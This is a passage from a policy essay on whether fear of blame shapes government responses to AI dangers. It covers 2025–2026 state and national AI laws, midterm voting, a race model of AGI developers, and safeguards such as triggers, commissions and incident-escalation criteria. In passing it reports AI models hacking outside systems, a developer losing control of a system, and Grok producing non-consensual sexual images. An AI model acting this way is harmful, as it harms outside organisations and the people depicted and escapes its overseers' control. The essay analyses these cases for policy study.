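New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face attack. Starting in January 2027, it will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed SB 315, a safety law for the most advanced models. California passed an AI law in 2025 and added more in September 2026.

These states began legislating when the evidence was weaker and no disaster had occurred, which is not what one would expect from the five-step argument. Their safety laws mostly require companies to disclose information rather than banning anything, and they apply to a few rich companies rather than to most voters. State politicians also don't have to worry about losing a race with China. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, the Republican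 who wrote the Utah bill, says states stepped in because Congress had not acted.

Fiefia's career suggests that proposing a precaution need not hurt a politician. In June, four months after the White House attacked his bill, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a primary, and few voters may have known about the bill, but his colleagues can see that it didn't stop him from winning.

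Some states have weakened their AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which Governor Jared Polis signed despite publicly expressing reservations. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, he signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits and the governor's doubts are enough to explain the change.

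### Europe, Britain and Australia

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the European Union's AI Act. The EU had set that date in 2024, so it was not reacting to the July attack. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission proposed the postponement under its own name in November 2025, amid complaints that regulation was holding back European companies. That does not look much like blame avoidance, although the official reason, that the technical standards were not ready, is the kind of excuse a blame-averse official would like. The July attack also gave the EU little reason to hurry the postponed rules, because they mostly concern unfair or unsafe uses of AI rather than agents that hack other companies.

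Britain fits the blame-avoidance account better. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later, the government's own AI Security Institute was publishing some of the most worrying test results in the world, but nobody in government had brought forward a bill, so no minister had needed to refuse one.

However, the best-documented reason for the delay to the bill is ministers' wish to stay in line with the Trump administration, which the Guardian reported in February 2025 as one of their motives. They may also have feared driving away investment. Their caution has left them open to blame after a disaster, because critics could compare the manifesto with the institute's reports.

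Australia's parliament held a hearing after an AI-related breach of the government's website. A hearing could serve as a way to delay, because members can question people in public without deciding anything. But Australia has little control over how an American company trains its models. The government had also dropped a plan for mandatory AI safety rules in December 2025, before the breach, and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. That decision was at least partly about economic growth.

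### What American voters punished

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most midterm voters thought AI was doing more harm than good.

It is harder to tell whether AI decided votes. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But a voter can call several issues major, and CBS News found that data centres were not the most important one. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Wisconsin poll in which people strongly opposed data centres but ranked them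 below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Voters expressed their views most clearly in direct votes. They approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to Free Press Journal. The results resemble those of referendums on disaster prevention, in which voters supported precautions they might otherwise never have noticed. However, data centres are easier to notice than levees, and voters had many complaints about them that were unrelated to disasters.

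Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Among those who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first, since people already tired of the Republicans may have turned against data centres because Trump liked them.

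The reasons people gave matter more for the five-step argument. The most common was environmental damage, which 28% of respondents mentioned. Noise and other effects on daily life came next at 15%, followed by general distrust of AI at 13% and utility bills at 10%. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) similarly describes candidates campaigning on lost jobs, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots. Voters mostly objected to harms they could see or expected to feel soon. The election therefore doesn't show that they would punish a politician for ignoring the risk of losing control of AI.

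Opposition to data centres produced the best documented fear of blame in any of these cases. Earlier in the year, the Republican committee for Senate elections warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, an Ohio senator who had voted for tax breaks for them and went on to lose his election. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but as opposition grew he announced a halt to new permits for data centres. His opponent said the halt existed "in name only", and Abbott lost too. He had tried what Weaver calls jumping on the bandwagon, apparently too late, although he might have lost whatever his record in such a bad year for Republicans.

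Trump, who can't run for president again, did not change his position. Three days after the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Some Republicans who had to face voters did change theirs, which is what one would expect if fear of losing office matters. But the fear pushed them towards restricting the industry rather than delaying action.

Congress also seems to have heard voters' complaints. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for households against data centres' energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ten days later, Trahan was still publishing changes to the FRONTIER Act.

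### Three predictions

If fear of blame drove the response to AI danger signals, we would expect governments to do more once warnings are public and on record, to give duties to somebody else, and to put off awkward decisions until after elections.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More action after recorded warnings | The accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed a summer of public incidents | Britain has no bill despite its own institute's findings, and New York legislated before the incidents |
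| Duties go to somebody else | The accord relies on companies and their auditors | The White House fights state laws, and congressional committees compete for control of AI |
| Decisions wait for elections | The force reports in February, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing after the vote | The accord came five weeks before the election, and Abbott halted permits before it |

The first prediction is a poor test on its own, because a government that cared only about the public would also do more as the evidence improved. A better test would compare how officials reacted to the same warning in private and in public. The closest example comes from a company. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI paused some training only after the incidents. Public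 embarrassment may have prompted the pause, but so may the hacking itself, which was much stronger evidence than the earlier warnings.

Blame avoidance explains the federal government's response poorly, because a government trying to avoid blame would have no reason to fight the states over who should regulate a dangerous technology. Its reliance on outside auditors is weak evidence of blame avoidance, since the FRONTIER Act would also use them even though its sponsors are asking for more responsibility.

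The timing in Congress fits the third prediction, but it also fits an ordinary election-year calendar. Democrats who wanted tougher rules also had an honest reason to wait, because they expected to have more votes in January.

No statement or document in these cases shows a national leader holding back on AI safety for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. This is only weak evidence that the motive was absent, because politicians rarely admit to it and Baldwin's experience would discourage them from doing so. But Trump and his officials have openly given other reasons and acted on them at some political risk. Blame avoidance explains Britain's lack of an AI bill, and the Republicans who changed their minds on data centres, better than it explains the White House's actions.

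Real uncertainty partly explains governments' delay, since it is a fair reason not to ban a type of model yet. But it is a poor reason to keep incident reporting voluntary, as Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules implies. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting laws do not adequately cover how companies use AI to build more AI.

### Whether a small disaster would change anything

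Some people expect governments to act after a "warning shot", a first AI disaster that is serious but limited. Drug regulation offers a good precedent. In 1962 a bill to make American drug companies prove that their products worked had run into trouble in Congress. That summer newspapers reported that thalidomide, the sedative that Frances Kelsey held back, had nearly gone on sale in the United States. Congress passed a stronger bill by October. The harm had mostly happened abroad, but the victims were visible, the cause was clear and Congress already had a bill to work from.

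A disaster can also leave the law unchanged. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. This case too had visible victims and a simple proposal, but gun rights had organised defenders and the parties had already taken sides.

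Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect no change. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both rivals, whoever caused it. Tan argues that under these conditions the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first.

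A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first company to release its system gains 100 if all goes well, and the second gets nothing. Whichever company goes first, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 2,000. A company can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110 if it goes first and −200 if its rival does. Going first is better by 90, although both companies would be better off if neither released a system. If each would lose 4,000 in a disaster, the figures become −310 and −400, and the difference is still 90.

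Suppose a smaller disaster convinces both companies that the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If the loss from a catastrophe is still 2,000, going first is worth −530 and going second is worth −600. The advantage of going first falls from 90 to 70, so both companies keep racing. Tan concludes that warning shots will fail because the winner still gets the whole prize.

Trump talks about AI as if he were in this game, saying there will be no second place. A president who believes that will not slow down when the danger grows. But the conclusion depends on each side being certain that the other will go ahead. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the race is already under way.

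OpenAI's pause fits poorly with Tan's model, because one of the leading companies in the race slowed part of its work after a warning, though no law required it to. But the exception was limited. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, and it launched a new range of AI products on the day its president signed the accord.

The model also has no voters or legislators, so it can't show that they would ignore a disaster. It does suggest that legislators could make waiting the better choice by passing a liability law. If the company that went first had to pay an extra 1,000 for a catastrophe, going first in the original example would cost it another 100 on average, and waiting would be better by 10. Tan recommends this kind of liability, along with sharing the winner's gains. A warning shot that led Congress to pass such a law could therefore slow the race even if it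 didn't frighten the companies. The law would work only if the companies could pay and expected someone to survive the catastrophe to collect the money.

Its supporters would need a draft ready, as the drug reformers did in 1962. Trahan has one, the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer whose AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because AI might improve faster than legislators can write a law.

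## Arrangements that change who is blamed

A country can change how a minister would be blamed instead of hoping for a braver one. Her threshold for building the flood barrier depends on the blame for a false alarm (*F*), the blame for a missed threat without an excuse (*M*), the share of *M* that people excuse (*e*) and the chance that people mistake successful prevention for a false alarm (*u*). Four arrangements are meant to change different parts of this calculation.

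| Arrangement | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Triggers agreed in advance | Lowers *F*, because she followed a rule, and lowers *e* once the trigger is met |
| An independent commission | Moves *F* and *M* to people who don't face voters |
| Cross-party commitment | Lowers *F*, because her rivals backed the precaution too |
| A duty to record and answer warnings | Lowers *e* |

### Triggers agreed in advance

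Disaster agencies have the most experience with triggers. Before the flood or storm season, an agency and its funders agree which forecast will trigger the release of money, who will receive it and who will do what. *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response* describes this as making action the default when predicted risk rises. If an official sends aid and the flood never comes, they can point to the rule. They have little excuse for holding aid back once the trigger is met.

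In the earlier example, a strong excuse gave the minister a threshold of 67%. A trigger that halved *F* would lower it only to 50%, but one that also weakened her excuse, cutting *e* to 20%, would lower it to about 6%.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked triggers that the United Nations tried out on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in July 2020. The first required a more than 50% chance, forecast ten days ahead, that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running. Forecasts met this threshold on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began phoning households to check their details. The second required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which came on 11 July. The programme then sent 23,434 households enough money for about two weeks' food by mobile phone. More than half received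 it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. In 2019, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the flood peaked.

Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists that got nothing because they had no working account with the one payment company the programme used. Three months later, children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. Nobody assigned the money at random, and the main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much paying early helped. In a smaller scheme, the Red Cross gave supplies to 855 people before a storm in 2022. The Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports no significant difference in health or lost belongings.

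Triggers inevitably produce false alarms. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, point out that an agency that acts whenever a reliable forecast reaches 75% should expect to act in vain about a quarter of the time. The Red Cross has had a worse record with a simplified type of plan that it introduced in 2022. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) reports five activations by June 2025, in Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Greece, Nepal and Djibouti. The hazard occurred in only the first three, and in two of those the agencies acted later than planned. The review still recommended letting the plans run for five years instead of two and exploring larger budgets. But the Red Cross was reviewing its own scheme, and an opposition party might have judged two false alarms in five more harshly.

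Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people who work on such schemes and interviewed six. Several said it was hard to explain a trigger that seemed to have gone wrong. One said that when there is a hiccup, "the forecast and the trigger get blamed" because people don't understand them. That would suit an official who fears blame, but people may then stop trusting the scheme.

Forecast-based aid is also an easier case than the minister's barrier. Cash doesn't prevent a flood, so everyone can see afterwards whether the flood came, and *u* is close to zero. The aid is much cheaper too. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 activations that year at a total of almost $120 million, or about $800,000 each. The barrier would cost more than a thousand times as much as a typical activation. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*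 argues that inexpensive measures can tolerate more false alarms than costly ones.

A trigger can even strengthen an official's excuse for ignoring dangers it doesn't cover, because she can say that she followed the rule. When severe floods hit Pakistan in September 2025, the Red Crescent did not activate its simplified plan because the river it was monitoring had stayed below the threshold. Much of the damage came from flash floods outside the plan's area.

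The alternative is to let people override the rule. In December 2020 a storm approached Mozambique with forecast winds of 117 km/h, just under the 120 km/h trigger. Forecasters warned that it could strengthen quickly, so the Red Cross and its partners sent supplies to 1,500 households anyway. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’*, written by two Red Cross advisers, reports that the storm did less damage than forecast. It describes the decision as worthwhile, partly because the same households used what they had learned when a cyclone came a few weeks later. If the decision had turned out badly, though, critics could have asked why anyone had acted below the agreed trigger.

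### When the people bound by a rule can change it

The main objection to triggers is that politicians who set one can also remove it. Weaver notes that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts shortly before elections. In the United States, President Obama and Republicans in Congress agreed to automatic spending cuts that were meant to be unpleasant enough to force a better deal. They postponed the cuts due in January 2013, but the cuts did begin that March.

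Anthropic set itself a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had announced no pause under the old pledge before dropping it.

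A company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals that continue, so there was a case for revising the pledge whatever anyone thought of Anthropic. Revising it was also less risky for the company's reputation than breaking it later would have been. Critics in February could object to the new wording, but they couldn't point to a dangerous model released in breach of the pledge. A minister could likewise raise the trigger for her barrier from 5% to 20% in a dry year, when few people would notice.

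In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies resist fixed triggers because such triggers expose awkward trade-offs and limit managers' freedom. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file time-stamped plans for particular emergencies, stating what would make them act and what they would do. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act once their own trigger was met.

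A bond would penalise waiting even if no disaster followed. If losing the bond hurt the minister half as much as being blamed for a false alarm, her threshold in the earlier example would fall from 67% to 33%. She could still file a vague plan, or replace it before the danger arrived. Mengesha also suggests that only the participants and the registry might see the individual plans, in which case voters could not use them to hold anybody responsible.

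A contract with an outside party is harder to rewrite. Thompson and Gibbins explain that aid funds can buy reinsurance only if their triggers are fixed and measurable, because insurers won't sign a contract that depends on a committee's judgement. A government that had sold bonds or bought insurance on the same terms would have to renegotiate any change with investors or insurers who had no stake in its next election.

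### Giving the decision to a commission

The American commissions on military bases successfully shifted blame for closures away from Congress. Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the defence secretary proposed a list of closures and a commission revised it. The president and Congress could then accept or reject the list only as a whole, and it took effect unless Congress voted it down. A member of Congress could therefore oppose closing the base in her district without preventing the closure. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 100 major bases.

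Politicians still found ways to interfere. In 1995 the commission's closure list included two large Air Force depots, in California and Texas. President Clinton accepted the list but announced that private companies would do much of the depots' work on the same sites, and Republicans accused him of chasing votes in two big states. The next round of closures did not come until 2005, and Congress repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for another after that.

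The commissions took blame away from members of Congress for a loss that was certain to occur. With an uncertain threat, however, whoever takes over the decision can make either kind of mistake. If a flood commission decided on the barrier, its threshold would depend on which mistake its members feared more. Commissioners worried about an angry treasury might wait as long as the minister would, while those who expected to face an inquiry after a flood might build unnecessary barriers.

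Delegation can also hide responsibility. If a commission can only advise, the minister can blame it for a flood, and the commission can blame her for ignoring its advice. The base closure procedure reduced this problem because the president and Congress had to take a public position on a specific list. A similar rule for flood defences would let construction begin unless the minister rejected the commission's whole programme in writing, which would make it harder for her to avoid blame.

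Weaver counts far more failures than successes among such commissions. For example, one on the federal deficit needed a large majority of its members to support its plan before submitting it to Congress, and too few did. He thinks commissions work best when the parties mostly agree on the policy but want protection from angry voters.

Committees are also useful where nobody can write a numerical trigger. The Start Fund, which pays for emergency aid, relies on a committee with rotating members, and has released money ahead of a feared disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in people crossing the border in Costa Rica. Thompson and Gibbins say such committees can consider more kinds of information than a trigger can, but may be slower and less consistent. Many AI dangers also lack a numerical trigger, because there is no equivalent of a river gauge for them.

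### Parties that commit together

If the opposition has voted for a flood barrier, it can't easily call the barrier a waste of money later. The Democrats who controlled Congress in 1976 had voted to pay for President Ford's swine flu programme, and swine flu was a minor issue in that year's election. This is consistent with the idea that shared votes reduce blame, although voters may have cared more about other things. The Democrats' votes did not protect David Sencer, the official who lost his job.

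Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set long-term limits on emissions, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. For well over a decade, neither main party proposed repealing it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Her party had governed for most of the intervening years, so a party can evidently turn against a precaution it once supported when its leaders and voters have changed.

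Agreement is also hardest to get on uncertain threats, where it would be most useful, because they have no clear deadline. Weaver describes how a commission that included politicians from both parties laid the groundwork for rescuing the American state pension system in 1983. The effort came very close to failing, even though the parties were under intense pressure because the system was within a few months of being unable to pay full benefits.

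The effect also depends on what the parties agree to do. If a joint commitment to build cut *F* from 1 to 0.2, the 67% threshold would fall to 29%. But if the parties agreed to wait for more evidence, neither could attack the other after a flood. If that halved *M*, the threshold would rise to 80%. Voters who wanted to punish the decision would also have no major party to turn to.

### Warnings that require a reply

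A coroner in England or Wales who sees a risk of further deaths can write to anyone able to reduce it, and the recipient must reply within 56 days. Eric Pickles had a similar duty to reply when a coroner wrote to him about the Lakanal House fire. That duty put his promise of new fire guidance on record, but it did not require anyone to check whether he kept it.

The American version includes more follow-up. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The board publishes the replies and tracks what happens next. It has long reported that recipients accept more than four-fifths of its recommendations. The rate may be high partly because the board recommends things that recipients are willing to do. The board also usually makes its recommendations after a crash has shown that the danger is real.

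One drawback is that officials, who already have reason to put remote threats in writing, might warn of everything. Suppose a minister gets ten serious warnings a year and one proves right. If her officials protect themselves by adding 190 warnings about remote threats, only one in 200 proves right. After a disaster, she can show the inquiry all 200 and ask how she was supposed to pick out the right one, so *e* goes back up. President Bush could have made a similar argument about the more than 40 articles on bin Laden in his daily briefs in 2001.

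A rule could require each adviser to state the probability of a threat and the cost of acting on it. Reviewers could later compare those probabilities with what happened. If an adviser had rated fifty separate threats at 10% each, about five of them should have happened. An adviser whose threats almost never happened would lose credibility, which gives her a reason not to exaggerate. This check works only for threats that are common enough to count, and the worst ones are too rare.

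### Escalating AI incidents between governments

Published criteria for AI incidents would combine a trigger with a recorded warning. An official who alerted other governments could say that she had followed the criteria, and those governments could not claim ignorance. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI helped to cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether the incident was a near miss. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a system, call for escalation even if nobody has been hurt. This is modelled on the rule that governments must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

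Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower level of alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked best on single, serious events, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. They worked less well on harms that build up. At the peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent, but a single image would not have been severe enough to count. The case qualified because one criterion allows assessors to group related incidents.

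Even then, the result depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm linked to chatbots met the severity threshold in any single category of their scale. Officials who didn't want to escalate those cases could have used the same criteria to justify doing nothing.

One of the three discarded incidents was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the attack. This exclusion is reasonable for a system meant to coordinate governments, but it shows how a published rule can excuse silence about anything it does not cover.

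Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on paper by applying them to incidents they had selected, and they accept that other assessors might reach different answers. Most of the incidents were already well known, so the test can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce in everyday use. It also didn't involve any officials who would be blamed for a false alarm.

The criteria would also depend on reports from AI developers, who, as Gomez and colleagues observe, have the least reason to make them. Existing laws do little to change this. California's SB 53, for example, treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a critical safety incident only if harm follows. Until then, a government may have no warning on record, and it still has its excuse for waiting.
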